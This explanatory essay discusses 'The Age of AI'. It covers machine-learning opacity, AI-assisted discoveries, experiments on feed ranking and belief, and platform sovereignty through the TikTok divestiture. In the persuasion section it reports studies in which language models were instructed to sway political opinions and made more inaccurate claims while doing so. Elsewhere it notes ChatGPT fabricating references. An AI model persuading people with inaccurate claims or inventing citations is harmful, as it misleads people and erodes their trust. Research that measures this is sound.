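# "The Age of AI" on network platforms, information and human identity

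## What is "The Age of AI", and what does it claim about human reason?

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021) is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher about how artificial intelligence may change knowledge, politics and how people see themselves. Kissinger, who died in 2023, was US secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then was executive chairman of Google and its successor, Alphabet, until 2017. Huttenlocher is a computer scientist and the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was also on Amazon's board when the book came out. He had studied computer science and cognitive psychology, worked on machine vision, and with colleagues done some of the first studies of how communities form on social networks, according to Zewe (2022), in *Dan Huttenlocher ponders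 our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*.

In 2016 Schmidt persuaded Kissinger to attend a lecture on AI at the Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of politicians and business leaders. At 98, Kissinger told TIME in *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* that Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. The two later brought in Huttenlocher for his technical competence, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year. Huttenlocher recalled that he began talking, and sometimes arguing, with Schmidt in New York, when Cornell Tech, the graduate school he was founding, rented space in a Google building. Kissinger published "How the Enlightenment Ends" alone in The Atlantic in 2018. The joint essay *The Metamorphosis* followed there in 2019, and the book grew out of it. Huttenlocher told Zewe that people who study the ethics of computing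 usually look at the current problem, which he called vital, and that the three wanted to supply the historical and philosophical background.

The book has seven chapters. The first three cover the present state of AI, the history of human thought and the development of AI. Chapter four is about global network platforms, chapter five about security, chapter six about AI and human identity, and chapter seven about the future.

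The platform and identity chapters both use a few technical terms. Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of having a programmer write out its behaviour as rules. An engineer chooses an objective, the quantity the system should maximise (such as games won or time spent on a site), and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is high. Nobody decides what any one of those numbers stands for, which makes it difficult to say why a learned system gave a particular output. This difficulty is called opacity. Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, contrasts learned systems with older software in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology. If an early chess program sacrificed pieces too freely, its programmers changed a few coefficients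 and looked at the results, but a learned system has no coefficient marked "sacrifices" to change.

A network platform is a digital service, such as Google or Facebook, that gives its users value by bringing them together in large numbers, often across borders. These services have a positive network effect, meaning each becomes more valuable to a user as more people join. They matter to the argument about reason because of their size. Huttenlocher told the interview site Thought Economics that social media and search could not operate at their present scale without AI, since they involve billions of pieces of content a day. Most people therefore already get much of what they read through opaque systems.

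### From faith to reason to something else

The authors base their argument on history. In The Atlantic, they wrote that medieval Europeans interpreted the universe as a creation of the divine. When the Christian Church split, philosophers looked for another unifying idea and found it in reason and experiment. Printing helped by letting scholars copy, check and share one another's findings. The authors call the roughly 300 years since then the Age of Reason, meaning the period in which human reason was the main way of explaining the world. Historians usually use the name for a shorter period.

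*The Age of AI* argues that AI ends human reason's monopoly. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay the same authors wrote around the time of the book, describes AI as coming to perceive aspects of the world faster than people do, differently, and sometimes in ways people do not understand. Kissinger told TIME that in the world of reason he grew up in, each piece of evidence supports the next, but with AI "you come up with a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." People who accept such conclusions are neither reasoning their way to them nor taking them on religious faith. Huttenlocher described "a new form of understanding that's not human reasoning, nor faith" to Thought Economics, and added that nobody quite knows what it is or will be. This leads the authors to ask what human beings are if machines also "think".

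The argument makes two claims of very different strength. The first is the factual claim that learned systems find results people had missed, and that their builders often cannot say how. The second, that this amounts to a new way of knowing, needs more support than the authors give it. Someone who trusts a thermometer without understanding thermodynamics is still using reason, because anyone can check the instrument's record. A third way of knowing would begin only where people accepted outputs with no independent check. The authors also waver on how much to credit to the machine. In 2019 they wrote that AI does not reflect on itself and that what it can do is help discover associations between data and actions; two years later they described it as perceiving reality.

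In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the three recast their argument as a gap between knowledge and understanding in the Wall Street Journal essay *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. On their account, Enlightenment science advanced in steps that people could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. A large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) instead absorbs more writing than any person could hold and returns an answer without its sources or the reasons behind it. They conclude that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They think AI coupled with human reason should be a stronger means of discovery than reason alone, but they also warn that an instrument which seems to know everything could revive mysticism and obedience. The third way of knowing reappears in that warning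 as a danger.

### AlphaZero, halicin and GPT-3

"The Age of AI" supports its claims mainly with three examples. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games to learn from. AlphaZero played against itself, and the training procedure kept adjusting it towards the moves that won. In less than 24 hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program, and it played moves that experts found counterintuitive or thought were wrong. The former world champion Garry Kasparov said it had shaken the game "to its roots".

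So machine learning did find something people had not found in centuries of play. Researchers have also tested whether people can learn what it found. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for strategic concepts. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent, which showed that it carried usable information, and if a statistical comparison showed that it was missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then spent a fixed amount of time studying example positions for each concept, along with parts of AlphaZero's search through possible continuations. All four did better afterwards than at baseline. The sample is small, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, the result counts against the idea that people can never understand machine discoveries, since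 these concepts were opaque only until researchers built a method for extracting them.

Halicin is an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with machine learning in 2020. In their Wall Street Journal essay, the authors present it as the product of modelling millions of compounds in days and of exploring "previously undiscovered and unexplained methods of killing bacteria". The method in the study, which Jonathan Stokes and colleagues published in *Cell*, is less mysterious. The team trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to score other chemical collections and chose candidates by score, chemical structure and availability, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*. Halicin was an existing compound that researchers had first studied as a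 diabetes treatment, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence in Antibiotic Development*. The screen that fits the essay's "millions" covered 107 million compounds and yielded eight other molecules, not halicin.

Researchers also know how halicin works. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across the membrane that encloses the cell's interior, and draw energy from it. Halicin collapses that difference, a mechanism that *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* describes as novel. Its chemistry has some precedent, since *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two older antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also carry a nitro group. It remains unclear why the network gave this molecule a high score, which is opacity in the sense defined above. That is a separate question from how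 the drug kills bacteria, which laboratory work answered without anyone having to explain the score. The case for halicin rests on tests in cultures and infected mice, the kind of step-by-step testing that *The Age of AI* associates with the Enlightenment.

The third example is the weakest. "The Age of AI" holds that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, produced text that met Alan Turing's standard of behaviour that an observer cannot tell from a human being's. The book cites no trial in which judges tried to tell the difference. Thought Economics printed a conversation with GPT-3 above its Huttenlocher interview. Asked whether it was sentient, the model answered that it felt sentient but had "not translated that into self awareness". The answer is fluent, but a careful judge would have had little trouble telling it from a human's. More importantly, imitating human writing is not a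 discovery about the world, and the imitation can be convincing without being accurate. When the authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, they got one real title, with the wrong date, among convincing fabrications.

### Certainty without understanding

Later language models supply the example that GPT-3 could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge says he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language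 in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

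Understanding of the proof has come more slowly. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. Quanta Magazine reported in *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline of the argument makes no sense to experts in the field, one of whom wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide for human readers, reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

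The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) described this situation before it arose. In *After Math*, written in September about an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow, they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without grasping the argument, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can share and build on. Mathematicians used to get both together, since nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI can produce the logical proof without the intelligible one. They conclude that a certified answer alone is not yet a solution.

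This is the best single piece of evidence for the gap between knowledge and understanding that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher described in 2023. But they expected that the truth of generative AI would need "entirely different methods" of justification and might never be as absolute as that of Enlightenment science. This proof's justification is as absolute as any in mathematics, and anyone with a computer can test its small steps without trusting Claude. The gap may also narrow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge expects massive simplification and admitted he had let the proof run long partly as a joke. Within five days, a group at Anthropic had posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026)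 reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson nonetheless expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### Kant, and the lessons of history

Rotenberg objects to how "The Age of AI" uses Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argued that people know the world only as their own minds structure it. "The Age of AI" takes this as preparation for an age in which AI has knowledge of a reality beyond human perception. Rotenberg responds with Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?" and its motto, *sapere aude* ("dare to know"), which calls on people to have the courage to use their own understanding. Kant distrusted guardians who impose their judgement on others, and Rotenberg finds it hard to imagine him welcoming opaque and unaccountable machines in that role. Rotenberg suspects that the Age of AI is a step back to an Age of Faith, with an "AI priesthood" expecting the public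 to accept its predictions. Galileo's telescope, by contrast, helped people challenge the authorities of the day.

The two sides of Kant are compatible, since a person can hold that reason has limits and that everyone must still use it. The authors share some of Rotenberg's fear. They compared AI to the oracle of Delphi in 2019, and Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that without broad understanding AI "could become another type of God", which he said people must not allow. They and Rotenberg disagree mainly about whether AI's opacity is unavoidable. In a sentence that Rotenberg quotes, the authors state flatly that "humans will remain unaware of what it is learning". He thinks a society can insist on transparency. The grandmasters' study and the laboratory work on halicin support his view, because people who put in the effort worked out much of what the machine's output did not explain.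 The Riemann proof supports the authors' view, at least for now.

Major Donald Williams Jr. of the US Air Force raises a different doubt in his review for Æther, published by the Air University. He finds the case for AI as a revolution compelling but the history behind it thin. *The Age of AI* suggests that AI will explain reality next, as faith and reason once did. Williams objects that this comparison does not show whether AI is unlike every earlier technology, including ones that profoundly changed human behaviour, such as automatic weapons.

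His doubt is stronger than he makes it sound, because people knew that things were true without understanding why long before machine learning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain in 1971. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer search too long for anyone to check by hand. AI may well produce such cases faster and in many more fields at once, but that is a claim about quantity, and a story about the passage from faith to reason cannot establish it. Huttenlocher calls the movable-type printing press the closest analogy to AI, and concedes that leaps of this size are very hard to understand before they happen.

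## How do AI-run platforms shape what people see and believe?

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued in The Wall Street Journal that because Google, Twitter and Facebook use AI to collect and filter more material than their users or employees can, AI is making decisions "about what is important—and, increasingly, about what is true". In support, they cite Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegation that the company knows its filtering worsens misinformation and mental illness. Her allegation does not establish whether platforms determine what people believe, which researchers have since tested directly.

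The argument is strongest on the scale of the filtering. Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that AI makes tens of billions of decisions a day about what people see and how they communicate, and he holds that search and social media could not run at their present size without it. Part of that work is enforcing a platform's rules on more posts than any staff could read, and he is plainly right that this requires AI. The argument is weaker when applied to how a social feed is ordered. A list of the newest posts from the accounts a person follows needs no machine learning, and X, formerly Twitter, still offered one in 2023 alongside its ranked feed.

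### From a click to a ranked feed

Feed ranking is the automated choice of which posts or results a user sees, and in what order. The platform records which posts each person clicks, shares or replies to, and how long they linger. A model trained on those records then predicts how likely the person is to respond in each of these ways to each post that could appear. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In a simple version, a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to give the post a score. The weights set the system's objective by determining how much each kind of engagement counts. The platform puts the highest-scoring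 posts at the top, and whatever the person does next becomes new data for the model.

In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of clicking post A and an 8% chance of sharing it, and a 20% chance of clicking post B and a 1% chance of sharing it. If the platform ranks posts only by expected clicks, B scores 0.20 and A scores 0.10, so B comes first. If a share counts as much as five clicks, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.50 and B scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25, so A comes first. With the same posts and the same user, A comes first whenever a share counts for more than about 1.4 clicks. Neither scoring method measures whether a post is true.

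The claim that "AI decides what is important" therefore conflates two decisions. The learned model estimates the probabilities, and its opacity makes those estimates hard to explain. People at the company choose what the system should maximise, and they could publish that choice.

Search engines raise the same question about what they are optimised for. According to Krishna Kumar's review, "The Age of AI" describes how they moved from data mining to machine learning within about a decade. They now learn from what a person and similar people have searched for, read and bought. Someone who has looked for gourmet food may be steered to designer labels when searching for clothes. The book describes search as optimised for the benefit of the person searching. Rotenberg objects in Issues in Science and Technology that the business also prioritises advertising revenue, its own related products and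 keeping people on its sites for as long as possible. The clothing example fits his account at least as well as the book's, because an expensive label benefits the seller whether or not it suits the shopper, who cannot tell whose benefit moved it up the page. Rotenberg contrasts this with a library's classification system, which is equally visible to those who supply information and those who look for it.

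### Does maximising engagement mean maximising outrage?

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt described the objective of social media more bluntly than the book describes that of search. In what he called a "somewhat cruel" view, a company tries to maximise revenue by maximising engagement, which it does by maximising outrage. "The system learned how to be outrageous," he said. He also expected AI to discover every human bias at scale, because someone would find a use for them.

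Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking tweets for engagement promotes outrage. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average). Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with ranking on, but users in this study said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

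Ranking posts by what people say they want to see is only a partial solution. When the researchers reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility both fell, but hostility fell almost entirely because the new order cut attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Engagement ranking did amplify anger, much as Schmidt described. His last step still goes too far, because outrage is only one of the things that hold attention. The ranked tweets made readers slightly happier as well as angrier. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that, for most of them, rearranged their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. The study tested five rankings: some promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties,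 one also demoted insults and outrage, and one added reputable news. Taken together, the five rankings cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. Use of X should have fallen too if outrage were the surest way to keep people on a site.

In 2023 Schmidt and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI was about to make social media much more toxic. Haidt's *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy* reproduces a passage they cut from the first draft, in which Schmidt admits he had been naively optimistic. He had thought too well of human nature, so he underestimated the damage that a few trolls and foreign agents could do with a large audience. He had also not understood how strongly partisanship would drive engagement. The Atlantic essay predicts that generative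 AI will add more garbage to public debate and give companies, criminals and foreign agents "personalized super-influencers". It also predicts that AI will make social media more addictive for children and strengthen authoritarian governments against democracies.

### What people see and what they believe

The Milli audit recorded what a feed shows and how readers immediately react, but lasting beliefs are harder to change. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same collaboration cut reshared posts or demoted sources that shared the user's politics, and also found no effect on attitudes.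 When the first of these results appeared in 2023, they were the best evidence that a platform can control what people see without changing their beliefs.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason to read those results differently. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also showed conservative posts about 20% more often and liberal posts about 3% more often.

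Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed some opinions. Among roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of views about policy and current news. For instance, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching did not change party allegiance or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

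Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and people still see posts from the accounts they follow after they leave that feed. If this is right, the Meta experiments tested whether removing a ranking system undoes its influence, not whether it had any. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently from everyone else.

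Another experiment changed the content of the ranked feed but left the ranking system in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). They suspected that hostile posts themselves harden people's views, whereas many researchers had suspected a loop in which people engage with politics they agree with, the system shows them more of it, and their views harden. They recruited 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 campaign and had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

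After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error that come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were similar in size and went in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

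Stray and colleagues found something similar over a much longer period. Their five rankings together narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, which is roughly how much it grows among Americans in two and a half years on average. Support for partisan violence did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The ranking that added news is the most relevant to the claim about truth in "The Age of AI". News made up as much as 15% of the feeds it produced, but the people who saw them scored no better on news knowledge.

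These experiments support the first half of the sentence from "The Age of AI" far better than the second, because ranking strongly affects what reaches people, while its measured effects on belief are small and depend on the platform and the question. The experiments may also underestimate ranking's effects on a whole society. Each changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users, so none could detect what happens when politicians and journalists write differently because a ranking rewards it.

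### When the filter writes the answer

People can compare the posts that a feed ranks, but a chatbot writes a single reply and the user does not see what it left out. That brings a machine closer to deciding what is true, and the measured effects on opinion are larger than those of feeds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of them with a model instructed to change their minds. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

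Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against Haidt and Schmidt's fear of personalised influencers, at least if personalisation is supposed to be what makes them persuasive. More troublingly, when one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

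*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested AI against skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply to their 54, and its advantage over them vanished when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt lied to.

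Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid, their text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the models were instructed to persuade. Asking a chatbot about the news is different, though someone who does so every day has far more than one conversation. The result closest to the concern about truth in *The Age of AI* is that participants could not screen out errors, so accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs the model.

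### Certificates or disclosure?

As a remedy, Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that cryptography could certify that a particular person had said something, and that machine-written text would lack the certificate however good it became. Digital signatures already work this way. A person signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that text. This would make it much harder to attribute invented statements to a politician. It would not show who composed the text or whether it is true, since a person can sign a falsehood or something a chatbot wrote.

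Huttenlocher added that "we need freedom of speech and expression for humans, not machines", and "The Age of AI" also says that AI speech should not be protected as part of democratic debate. But in the same answer he said that AI is never trying to fool anybody, because "it's always a human being". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if a person is responsible for every deceptive machine-written post, a rule against machine speech also restricts that person. A court would then have to decide when a writing tool becomes a speaker.

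Rotenberg shares Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's concern about disinformation but thinks a law requiring transparency would be more useful. It would let outsiders assess AI systems and let the public tell bots from human speakers. Haidt and Schmidt's five reforms borrow from both approaches. Three would have platforms authenticate all users, including bots, mark AI-generated audio and images, and open their data to users, officials and researchers. The other two would make platforms liable for some of what they promote and raise the age of "internet adulthood" to 16. Huttenlocher also contributed by organising the MIT engineering group with which Haidt and Schmidt discussed their ideas.

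Being able to tell bots from people would help anyone who wants to avoid bots, but it may do little to protect beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Giving outsiders access to platform data looks more promising. X had published source code a few months before Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, but they still needed feeds from several hundred volunteers to measure how far its ranking tilted away from news and towards activists. They had to pay the volunteers and build their own extension, and X could have changed its ranking halfway through without telling them. Requiring platforms to share data would remove much of this difficulty. It would also get round the opacity of rankings, because auditors can measure a ranking's effect on thousands of feeds without explaining any single choice.

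Huttenlocher also wants audits, arguing that society does not let people do these jobs unchecked. An audit can show what a ranking promotes, but someone still has to decide what it should promote. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that whether to let computers exploit human biases is "a legal and regulatory question not a business question".

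## Why do platforms raise a question of sovereignty?

In most countries, a foreign company that answers first to another government decides what feeds promote. This raises a question of sovereignty, which is a state's power to make and enforce rules within its territory, including rules for the digital services its people use. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, restates the book's definition of a network platform and argues that dependence on such services is a security problem. Positive network effects tend to leave only a few very large providers of each service. Most countries therefore use platforms that companies elsewhere design and host, and they depend partly on foreign regulators for continued access and updates. So much other business comes to rely on a successful platform that a country can hardly do without it, which gives leverage to those who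 can threaten to withdraw it.

### From links to leverage

Counting the possible links between users helps explain why larger networks attract more users. Each of n users can connect with n − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is n(n − 1)/2. Two separate networks of 100 people have 4,950 possible links each, or 9,900 in total. Merging them adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between people who could not reach each other before, bringing the total to 19,900. A newcomer choosing between a network of 150 people and one of 50 can reach three times as many people on the larger one, and joining it makes it slightly more attractive to the next person.

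The count gives every link the same value, though most users of a large service never contact one another and some of them send spam. It fits a video feed poorly, because most of what people watch there comes from strangers, and extra users help mainly by supplying more videos and more data for the ranking. The count also assumes that people use only one service and that separate services cannot connect. Email providers already pass messages to one another, and the EU's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging apps on request. Two connected networks of 100 users have the same 19,900 links as a single network of 200. Governments can therefore weaken the tendency towards a few giants by requiring services to connect, which makes the dependence Schmidt describes partly a result of policy.

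Schmidt is cautious about the last step, writing that withdrawal offers leverage "at least theoretically". A small example followed three years later. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and by May he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. This was the mechanism Schmidt had in mind, since a government had reached a foreign official through a company it regulates. But Khan could switch to another email provider. To coerce a whole country, a government would have to withdraw a service that the country's people could not replace quickly.

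### Four positions and "separate realities"

Schmidt wants governments to ask who designed a platform's AI, which country's rules it operates under, how it might affect social norms and institutions, and who can see the information it generates. The major powers approach platforms very differently. The United States restricts some foreign platforms and some technology exports, while critics inside and outside its government want antitrust action against the largest American platforms. Schmidt warns that these two aims may conflict. China supports platforms with global reach, tries to shape international technical standards, and bars the export of sensitive domestically developed technology.

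Europe has talent and a large market but no global platform of its own, which *The Age of AI* attributes to its many languages and separate national regulators. It uses access to its market to make foreign platforms change their conduct. The book argues that Europe must choose between siding with one power and balancing between powers, and that its countries will probably disagree, since France and Germany prize their independence while post-Soviet states are readier to join an American-led sphere. India has enough people and engineers to sustain platforms without foreign customers. It could follow its own path or take a leading role in a bloc of countries with compatible technology.

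If these positions harden, an industry meant to connect the world could divide it. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes the book's forecast that the industry may end up "uniting blocs of users in separate realities", with communication between them increasingly difficult. On this account, each region's AI learns from different people and follows different standards, so the systems become less alike. Kissinger offered a political reason to expect this when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that technology companies tend towards monopoly and that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology.

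The forecast is plausible, but AI need not be the cause. China's government had blocked Facebook and Twitter by 2009, well before machine learning selected most of what people saw online. The block had already put Chinese users in a separate information space.

### TikTok, from bans to a joint venture

TikTok, a short-video app created by the Beijing company ByteDance, is the best test of these claims. India banned it and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the border. Instagram and YouTube introduced short-video services in India within three months, alongside Indian rivals, so the ban on a Chinese platform also created an opportunity for American ones. In August 2020 President Trump issued an order against TikTok in the United States. Courts blocked the order, and President Biden revoked it the following year.

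American officials feared that China's government could influence TikTok's algorithm and obtain its users' data, since Chinese law obliges companies to assist with intelligence work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes Congress's response. In December 2022 Congress barred the app from federal devices. In 2024 it prohibited distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control. The law sets two conditions for a sale. No foreign adversary may control the app, so ByteDance must hold less than 20%, and the American business may have no "operational relationship" with its former owner, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm or agreements to share data.

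The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, citing the danger that China would collect Americans' data. It did not decide whether fear of a manipulated feed would have been enough. Two days after the ruling, TikTok briefly went offline, according to Caixin Global's *Trump signs deal keeping TikTok online with new US-controlled venture* (2025). President Trump, back in office, then repeatedly extended the deadline. The Justice Department assured Apple in a letter that the company had not broken the law by carrying TikTok, and irrevocably gave up claims against it. TikTok stayed in use because the executive chose not to enforce a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld.

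The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Politics* (2025) describes TikTok's future as a bargaining point in talks between the United States and China that also covered tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths. Negotiators reached a framework in Madrid in September 2025, and Chinese officials said they would review the necessary approvals. China's leverage came from its power to delay a sale. It did not need to threaten to withdraw the app, because the United States was already threatening to remove it.

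ByteDance completed the deal in January 2026. A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing US entities still run advertising and online shopping, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the legal limit, and remains the largest single shareholder. Three managing investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX, together hold 45%. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, points out that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier.

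Control of the algorithm is the hardest point to settle. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the venture operates independently and is retraining the recommendation system on American users' data. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis reported by Legis1, ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture. These findings are compatible, because a company can retrain a system it has licensed. But the Office's opinion, which concerns government devices, does not resolve whether the licence is compatible with the ban on an operational relationship. The opinion's account of the safeguards also comes from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. Senator Ed Markey (2026) complained in his May *Letter to TikTok USDS* that the venture had disclosed little about the safeguards. He had criticised the 2024 law as rushed, but he thought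 the security risk was real.

Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta have challenged the TikTok divestiture deal in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the deal leaves ByteDance able to push propaganda at Americans and take their data. The government replied that the engineers had sued too late and lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, as MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026) reports. The case was still open in June. Meanwhile, the government has acted as though the danger has passed. On 10 August, Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, told federal departments that their staff could use TikTok on government devices again.

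The TikTok case supports Schmidt's claim that a popular platform becomes hard to remove. Trump's order approving the sale mentioned the millions of Americans who enjoy TikTok every day, and the app's popularity protected it without any threat from Beijing. The case also offers some evidence for separate realities, because a system that learns only from American users may learn to rank the same videos differently from TikTok's system elsewhere. How far the two systems have diverged is unknown, and finding out would require an outside comparison of their feeds.

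### What Europe can enforce

The European Union has tried to change how foreign platforms behave without changing who owns them. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and to let outsiders examine parts of what they do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The breaches included a paid blue checkmark that misled users and an advertising archive too unreliable for researchers to use, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). A €550 million fine for the Chinese shopping site AliExpress followed in July 2026, over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026).

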